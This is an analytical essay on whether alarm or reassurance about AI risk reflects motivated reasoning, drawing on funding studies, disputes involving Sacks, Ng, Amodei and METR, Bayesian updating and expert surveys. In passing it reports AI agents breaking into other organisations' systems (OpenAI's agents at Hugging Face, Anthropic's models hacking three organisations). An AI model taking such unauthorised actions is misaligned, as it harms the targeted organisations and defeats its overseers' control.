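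The study compared 400 managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, with two other groups of 400. The first was analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so bonuses alone should not explain a difference between them and the managers. The second was lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location.

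| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Return lost by trading, compared with keeping the homes owned in early 2000 (percentage points, to the end of 2010) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap between managers and analysts in 2005 purchases was unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with lawyers was smaller and could have been chance. Managers sold slightly more homes in 2007 and 2008, but this seems to be mainly because some had lost their jobs. They did not protect themselves by borrowing a larger share of the price, and the homes they bought during the boom were no cheaper relative to their incomes.

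Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse on their own housing investments than managers at firms that bought them, by about 6 percentage points. If the issuers' managers had been cynically unloading assets they expected to collapse, they should have done better.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing how bankers are paid may not be enough to prevent another crisis, because pay does not explain why they risked their own money. But the study doesn't show that the bankers got their optimism from each other, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen careers in mortgages.

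A comparable study of AI staff would need data on private decisions that depend on their beliefs about AI. For claims about capability, researchers could check whether employees who say that AI will soon do most office work still pay for their children to train as accountants. For commercial prospects, they could measure how much company stock employees sell when they have the chance. Shares are a worse guide than houses, because loyalty affects whether people sell them, and cautious employees who believe in the company might still sell some to spread the risk. Good comparison groups would be engineers of the same age and income at software companies that don't train AI models, and lawyers in the same cities.

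The method would work badly for the gravest risks. A banker who foresaw a housing crash could limit his losses by renting, but no personal financial decision protects against human extinction. An engineer who thinks extinction is likely might still take out a 30-year mortgage, since she would need somewhere to live in the meantime. Beliefs about smaller dangers are easier to test. If a lab's staff recommend its agents to customers but won't give the agents access to their own bank accounts, they probably don't believe the recommendation.

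### Failures that need no biased mind

An organisation can also ignore bad news without anyone's wishes distorting their beliefs. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term strategic ignorance for the ways people and institutions benefit from not knowing things, particularly by avoiding blame later. An executive who never commissions a study of a product's harms can truthfully tell a court that she knew of none, even if she had a good idea of what the study would find.

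*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations that four Meta employees made to the US Congress. They said company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using Meta's virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, which would be hiding evidence rather than avoiding collecting it. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

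Strategic ignorance looks much like the avoidance of information in Bénabou's model, but it is motivated by liability rather than dread. If test results could never legally be used against a manager, she would have no reason to avoid testing because of liability, but she would still avoid it if she dreaded the results. A rule that punished companies for failing to test would make ignorance useless as a legal defence, though a frightened manager could comply and still explain the results away.

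Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster as the normalisation of deviance, which can happen without anyone avoiding information. The shuttle's designers had not expected any damage to the rocket seals. But because the shuttle kept returning safely, engineers compared each new case of damage with the last one instead of with the original design, so each step seemed small.

The same thing could happen at an AI lab. The invented lab whose safety limit was five failures in 200 tasks might once have had a limit of two, and raised it after releasing a model that failed four times and did no harm. This could happen without anyone wanting to believe that the new model was safe. The lab's mistake would be to treat a few harmless releases as strong evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

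Bénabou cites the official inquiry into Challenger as a striking record of groupthink, which puts his reading of the events at odds with Vaughan's. Researchers could help decide between the two readings by giving the engineering files, in their original order, to engineers with no stake in the launches. If Vaughan is right, these engineers should accept much the same risks as NASA did, but if denial was the main cause, they should object sooner.

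### Funding researchers who already agree

A company can also influence which evidence exists. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and formal models to argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher, provided that researchers use different methods and the field rewards those who are productive.

Suppose ten groups study whether a chatbot harms its users. Five run two-week experiments and usually find no harm, while five follow users for years and usually find some. The chatbot's maker funds the groups running short experiments, so they can publish twice as many papers as the others. About two-thirds of the papers now report no harm, though nobody has changed a method or a conclusion. The funded researchers win promotion, train more students and review other people's papers, and their methods come to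 seem standard. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe something similar in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where manufacturers backed scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective.

Several studies have counted the links between technology companies and researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 had received such money. The count rose to 32 out of 33 when they included past jobs and support during graduate study.

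These percentages leave out many professors whose funding is unknown. Across all 267, the share with direct funding could be from 29% to 73%. The figure of 32 out of 33 is probably too high, because one line on a CV can establish a link, but ruling one out requires a complete record. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn against generalising from four elite universities.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, covered far more of a single field, natural language processing, which produced today's chatbots. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was above one in three. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors. Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about, so a paper on parsing Finnish verbs counts the same as one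 on whether the company's own chatbot is safe. They would also miss a professor who lists only a university but relies on a company grant.

Affiliation and funding may also affect which papers people read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers are cited more often than others and cite more insular and more recent work. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would better equipment and research.

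The most detailed count of industry ties covers research on social media rather than AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether authors had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified them from only 20%. Ties were also found for 34% of the academic editors and about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named.

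Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had an industry tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration. Companies could have produced this concentration by backing sympathetic researchers or by preferring to work with people they knew. Research on how users share misinformation had more industry ties than average, while research on platform dynamics had fewer. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies that put the responsibility on users, though researchers who study platforms may also be less willing to work with companies.

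None of these counts shows that industry ties changed a finding. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that nutrition researchers have compared conclusions directly. Studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Researchers could also compare what industry-funded and independent groups conclude about the same AI risk.

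Even a large difference would not show that money had changed anyone's mind, so it would help to follow individual researchers over time, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest. If their conclusions were favourable before they joined or took money from a company, the company probably selected them for their views. If their conclusions became more favourable afterwards, while those of similar researchers without industry ties did not, the money or the company's outlook probably influenced them.

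## The case that alarm about AI is the motivated belief

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, thinks that money in AI makes the technology seem more dangerous than it is, whereas studies of industry funding usually look for money that makes a product seem safer. In October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar", he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writes that in Sacks's view at the time, AI was improving gradually, companies were competing, and predictions that AI would destroy humanity or replace most workers had been wrong. If Sacks was right, the people raising the alarm were the ones resisting evidence.

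### What alarm can buy

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, listed the possible rewards for raising alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch. A founder who warns investors that a technology could destroy the world also implies that it is worth a great deal. Rules can protect a company from competitors, because a large firm can afford safety tests and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their rivals, including those that release open models. Fear also brings attention at almost no cost, and it lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to reckless competitors. Legislators can present themselves to voters in the same way. New rules also create customers for businesses that sell help with compliance, a conflict of interest that Ng saw in a prominent backer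 of SB 1047, a proposed California safety law.

In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks similarly said that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had an incentive to amplify fear in an election season.

Most of these rewards would go equally to someone who privately thought the danger was nonsense, so the rewards explain sales talk better than belief. But Ng suggests how sales talk could turn into belief. He has seen people give a mild warning, receive praise or attention for it, and then give a stronger one. Later they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. After a few years they could be entirely sincere, and their private messages would match their speeches. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning much better than a secret strategy does.

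The timing of some warnings also supports this case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. A slowdown benefits companies that are already in the lead, and Amodei (2026) called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* once Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of everyone else and both were planning to sell shares to the public.

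### Salaries at safety organisations

People who work for safety organisations need donors to believe that the danger is high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One critic says it pays its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president Nate Soares $235,000. He argued that donations would probably dry up if the two men announced that the risk was low, and that their experience would be hard to use elsewhere. He was replying to someone who distrusted the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all valuable work, because of what they stood to earn. He thought that anyone who discounts the founders' optimism because of their financial interest should discount MIRI's pessimism for the same reason.

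Others replied that people who raise the alarm about AI are poorly paid by industry standards. They estimated that a researcher working on catastrophic risks at OpenAI could start on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Soares had been an engineer at Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency meant partly to leave him free to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying for an attempt to build AI as fast as possible, that safety might be a problem.

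The comparison with OpenAI works for experienced engineers, but less well for a junior researcher or campaigner who couldn't get a job at a lab and would earn much less at another charity. Money may also not be the main influence. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, says he was publicly sceptical about AI risk before he could profit much from it, and thinks friends and colleagues influence people far more than pay does. If he is right, a safety researcher whose friends are all alarmed could find it hard to stop worrying even if her salary were guaranteed.

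### Is METR independent?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. In a post on X quoted by Asianet Newsable, Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

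The investor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a widely read post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos repeated the claim, without checking it, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The article cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in their foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation.

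METR says it takes no money from Anthropic or any other lab, though labs give it free use of their models for testing. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises this candour but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, the company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

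These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they are weak evidence that people exaggerate AI risk, because an evaluator that depended on Anthropic would be tempted to call its models safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger TheZvi notes that METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Bass's theory avoids this problem by combining alarm about AI in general with reassurance about Anthropic. If the theory is right, METR should judge other labs more harshly than Anthropic. Researchers could check by asking METR's staff to judge test results with the companies' names removed.

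### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Coxon's colleagues reacted to his announcement as something they already believed, not as a marketing campaign, which is good evidence that the worry was sincere. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, and another said that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The Irish Times carried these messages in a New York Times report that drew on a dozen employees at several companies, some of whom were urging their bosses to pause. The messages don't rule out that campaigners helped Coxon plan the announcement. They also don't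 show how common such worries were, since employees who talk to reporters about AI risk are probably more worried than average.

Researchers elsewhere said similar things under their own names. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had no upcoming share listing to promote. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. If he is right, people inside the labs used to have a social incentive not to voice alarm.

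Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed him.

Sacks thought this looked like companies asking for permission to form a cartel. Amodei had indeed written that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and that a coordinated slowdown would let labs work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. A cartel would want that, but so would frightened competitors who didn't trust each other. The rivals' support also committed them to little. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside other labs, so it wouldn't have to slow down if they didn't.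 His public promise to let in independent evaluators, reported in Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), did not depend on what other labs did.

The specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general. Sacks objected that the labs wanted a government approval process to replace their liability for unsafe products. But in a second essay in November, which TheZvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. It would be strange for a company seeking protection to ask for this. However, Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

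If danger works as advertising, labs should also be keen to publicise their own accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from the summer. Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta attributed a similar break-in to a "misconfiguration", and Google disclosed three only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A simpler explanation for the alarm is that these accidents gave people new evidence.

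### When a costly act is evidence of sincerity

In his September post, Sacks said that if the labs found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done so, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A costly act is evidence of sincerity only if someone who was pretending would not have done it. Suppose a lab gains B from the publicity a delay brings and loses C in business, and that a worried lab also values the extra safety at V. A lab that is only pretending to worry will delay if B > C. A lab that really worries will delay if B + V > C. The delay therefore separates them only when

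B < C < B + V

In a hypothetical case, delaying a release costs a lab $500 million and brings publicity worth $200 million. A lab that is sincerely worried and values the extra safety at $400 million would delay, while one that only pretends to be worried would not. If the publicity were worth $600 million, both would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay whether a lab was sincere, even though it really did cost $500 million.

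Nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence whether its delay falls in this range. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because the company had already told investors so in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

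The publicity may have been valuable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. Tech Trenches warns against crediting the essay with the whole rise, since index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

The safety gained may have been small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put that rule into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress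 and found that it would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two. The modelled delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait.

If V is close to zero, the range nearly disappears, because a worried lab has barely more reason to delay than one that is only pretending to worry. But judging Anthropic's sincerity requires knowing how much the company itself values the delay. Amodei said the training delay was for protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment, and the number of days measures neither. So these criticisms are much stronger evidence that Anthropic's measures will do little to slow AI than that the company is pretending.

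Amodei has pointed to other sacrifices, such as holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, which he said had probably given up much of a lead of several months. That is a larger sacrifice than six weeks, but it is also the kind of advertisement Ng described, because a model too dangerous to release sounds like a very good one. Amodei was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed choices that suggest the opposite, including $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to stop on its own if it couldn't show the risks were under control. TheZvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little alternative.

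Coxon's resignation is clearer evidence, because he left a well-placed job ten weeks before the largest share offering on record. How much he gave up depends on the shares he had already earned, and he also gained a lot of attention.

Even a perfect test of sincerity couldn't show that a belief was unbiased, because people will also take personal risks on beliefs they have talked themselves into. For example, the Wall Street managers who bought second homes before the housing crash sincerely believed in the housing market.

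### Gaining from a belief and holding it because of the gain

Sacks and Ng show that alarm can benefit the people who express it, but this doesn't mean those people would think differently without the benefit. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, believes that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned and also that the company profits from how it presents the problem. Albergotti, after years of judging what companies say about themselves, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Ng himself warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he usually argues about the effects of policies instead.

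The same distinction applies to Sacks. He has invested in SpaceX, which is spending heavily on AI, so his opinion that the risks are manageable could make him money, but he might well hold it even without the investment.

Yudkowsky's history counts against the claim that people become alarmed about AI because they benefit from it, since he began warning about AI when his main backer wanted him to build it and years before the work paid well. Anthropic's staff are a harder case. Many probably joined because they were already worried, though their colleagues could still be keeping them worried. Neither Sacks nor Ng gives an example of alarmed researchers holding reassuring studies to a stricter standard than alarming ones.

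Interests may have more influence on what alarmed people think should happen next. The belief that best suits Anthropic is that AI is very dangerous but a careful company can build it safely. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" the risks can be very small. TheZvi complains that he asserts this without arguing for it, and calls it the only position that could justify Anthropic's strategy. Lifland, who doesn't run a frontier lab, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

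## The case that most of the disagreement is honest

Amodei, Häggström and Sacks may disagree about the danger because they started from different beliefs, rather than because of anything they gain by their opinions. People whose starting beliefs are far apart can treat the same evidence fairly and still disagree, sometimes more than they did before.

### How fair-minded people end up far apart

Suppose one observer thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and another thinks there is a 30% chance. These are their priors, the probabilities they give the claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. A safety test then produces a finding that both consider three times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability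 that it is false:

new odds = old odds × R

R is how many times likelier the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false, so here it is 3. One observer's odds rise from 1/99 to 3/99, a probability of about 3%, and the other's rise from 30/70 to 90/70, a probability of about 56%.

Both have tripled their odds, so neither has resisted the evidence. Yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 29 percentage points to 53. One now thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, and the other still thinks it very unlikely. In a public debate, each might suspect the other of ignoring the test.

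The two observers would move closer together if the evidence kept pointing the same way. After five such findings, the observer who started at 1% would be at 71%, and the one who started at 30% would be at 99%. This assumes that the findings are independent, since five tests with the same flaw provide little more evidence than one. Evidence about AI catastrophe rarely consists of clean, independent results, so people with different priors can continue to disagree for years.

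Neither prior is obviously unreasonable. One person could reach 1% by noting that no technology has yet wiped out humanity, and another person could reach 30% by asking how often a less intelligent species has kept control of a more intelligent one.

Honest people can also disagree about R. An engineer who distrusts the test might honestly put R at 1.2 instead of 3, as long as she distrusts its reassuring results just as much.

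### What bias would look like

Suppose the observers see eight findings, four alarming and four reassuring. Each alarming finding should multiply their odds by 3, and each reassuring one should divide them by 3. An observer who counts all eight ends with the odds she started with, but if she counts only the four she welcomes, her odds shift by a factor of 81.

| Starting belief | Counts all eight findings | Counts only the reassuring ones | Counts only the alarming ones |
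|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.5% | 97% |

Two people who both started with a prior of 30% could therefore end at 0.5% and 97% after seeing the same results, so their disagreement would not come from different priors.

Most real bias is probably milder. A weight w can describe it:

new odds = old odds × Rʷ

A finding given full weight has w = 1, and an ignored finding has w = 0. Someone who resists evidence gives unwelcome findings a lower w. Even half weight makes a large difference over time. Someone who starts at 30%, wants to be reassured and gives the four alarming findings half weight ends at about 5%.

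Most surveys of AI experts ask people what they believe only once, which cannot show how they reached that belief. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.5% may have ignored four alarming results, or may have started at 0.5% and weighed everything fairly. To tell the difference, someone has to know where she started and what evidence she saw, or show her matched findings that point in opposite directions, as in the capital punishment experiment that Kunda reviewed.

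### The trouble with explaining beliefs by motive

A motive for holding a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, any more than a surgeon's fee shows that an operation doesn't work. Motives are also easy to find on both sides. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* is an online discussion among people interested in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. It concerns a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave AI a much lower chance of causing extinction than experts in the field did. One commenter said that AI safety workers had a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another replied that such an explanation is "so easy to vary", since AI developers benefit just as much from playing the danger down and the same argument would work for nuclear war or climate change.

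Safety workers would need donors and AI companies would need customers whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, so learning about these motives should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The person who made this objection accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap between forecasters and experts, but wanted more evidence of it.

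Motive does matter when a listener has to rely on someone's word. Most people cannot test a frontier model, so they learn about it from those who can. Suppose a company with a safe model calls it safe 95% of the time, and a company with a dangerous model still calls it safe 80% of the time because it needs the sales. The claim "it's safe" then has an R of 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises a listener's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 54%. An outside tester with nothing to gain might call 90% of safe models safe and only 10% of dangerous ones. The same claim from that tester has an R of 9 and raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 90%.

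O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, similarly recommend scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. This scepticism should only move a listener back towards what she believed before she heard the claim. If she decides that a model is dangerous because its maker calls it safe, she has gone too far. She should be equally sceptical of a campaigner who would warn about any model. If the company publishes a test that others can repeat, she can judge the test, and the company's motives hardly matter.

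### Do researchers in industry see less danger?

If professional interests strongly shaped beliefs about AI risk, researchers at companies should see less danger than academics do. Anonymous surveys are a reasonable way to check this, because respondents have no customers to impress. But such surveys, like the Wall Street managers' home purchases, can show at most that a belief is sincere.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Individuals differed much more than the two groups did, with the middle half of all answers spanning 19 percentage points. Industry researchers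 were slightly more hopeful about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people, giving extremely good outcomes a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and some of their results do fit the theory that people's interests affect their views on AI. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of the researchers in firms named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations.

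But the two groups gave similar answers about a rule that could cost the industry researchers' employers a great deal of money. Among researchers in industry, 43% thought AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics.

Beliefs about the technology divided these researchers more than type of employer did. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who thought it was not. The figure was 7% for researchers at firms and 4% for those at universities. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, so respondents may have had different things in mind.

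O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The two groups differed most about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, while 36% of the public did. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms.

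Working on AI may make people hopeful about it, but hopeful people may also be more likely to choose the work, and researchers know more about what AI can do. The exact size of the gap in optimism means little because the researchers came from 92 countries.

O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people close to a technology are less certain about it than those further away. Their survey shows that researchers' worries vary widely, but it doesn't test MacKenzie's certainty trough because it left out the executives and investors whom MacKenzie would expect to be the most confident.

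*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey about particular arguments. It asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
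| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry mostly gave similar answers, while safety researchers were far more worried than either group. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, although it might slow them down. These averages are rough, since only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

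### Perhaps the sceptics have not heard the arguments

Many of the experts in Field's survey did not know the ideas behind the warnings. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 33% knew as little about the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

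Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or severe disempowerment, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Perhaps many experts have never come across the case for worry in any detail, rather than having rejected it.

Worried people have more reason to read about AI risk, and Grace and colleagues caution that this alone could produce the pattern they found. Another possible explanation is that some experts avoid an argument because they would rather not face it, as Bengio believes he did. But not knowing a term is weak evidence of avoidance, because experts are often ignorant of neighbouring fields. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning.

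Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. This is a good way to test whether learning the arguments changes people's minds, but with fewer than 30 people per passage, the study could detect only large effects.

Each side accuses the other of ignorance. More than half of the researchers who answered a question from Grace and colleagues thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

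### What the two sides say they disagree about

The two sides seldom disagree about what has already happened, according to *Why They Disagree*, a study of interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. Such disagreements should be common if one side were simply denying evidence. Researchers at INSEAD and two other business schools used language models to analyse the interviews. They compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk, broke each argument into premises, and looked for root disagreements, the ones that did not depend on any other.

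In the average pair, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Facts made up about 39% of the premises, so speakers mentioned them far more often than they disputed them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says nobody could control a superintelligent AI forever. According to the study, both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace as they have with other inventions, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. The study sums up the wider debate as "emergence versus design". Optimists tend to think developers decide what drives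 an AI will have, while pessimists tend to think developers can't foresee its abilities and failures.

These results make crude denial less likely, but they don't rule out motivated reasoning. A motivated speaker could most easily make a respectable case with claims about causes and the future, because nobody can check those claims yet. The study covers only the reasons people gave and does not address why they gave them.

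For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *Why They Disagree* notes that months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

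The gap between the two groups is so large that their failure to close it need not be stubbornness. A sceptic at 0.12% would need about five independent findings, each three times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not, to reach the worried group's 20%. If nothing in the discussions was evidence of that strength, honest sceptics and honest pessimists had no reason to move far. People who were refusing to listen would also have stayed put, so the lack of movement does not show that the disagreement was honest.

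*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also let experts respond to one another's reasons. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and arguments, and can then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the 272 experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about dangers with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

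We would expect honest people to disagree in this way, because priors matter most where there is least evidence. But Hutmacher and colleagues found that bias also seems to be worse when evidence is ambiguous, so this pattern doesn't favour either explanation. The Delphi study also can't show whether people inside the leading AI companies see the risks differently, because only nine of its experts said they worked for one.

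### How much depends on the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey by Grace and colleagues after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the questions didn't include an explanation of how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

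Other critics pointed out that the organisation behind the survey had received money from groups connected to effective altruism. The questions are public, so anyone who suspects bias for that reason can read and judge them.

The survey's results support Dietterich's worry about wording. One randomly chosen group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause that outcome.

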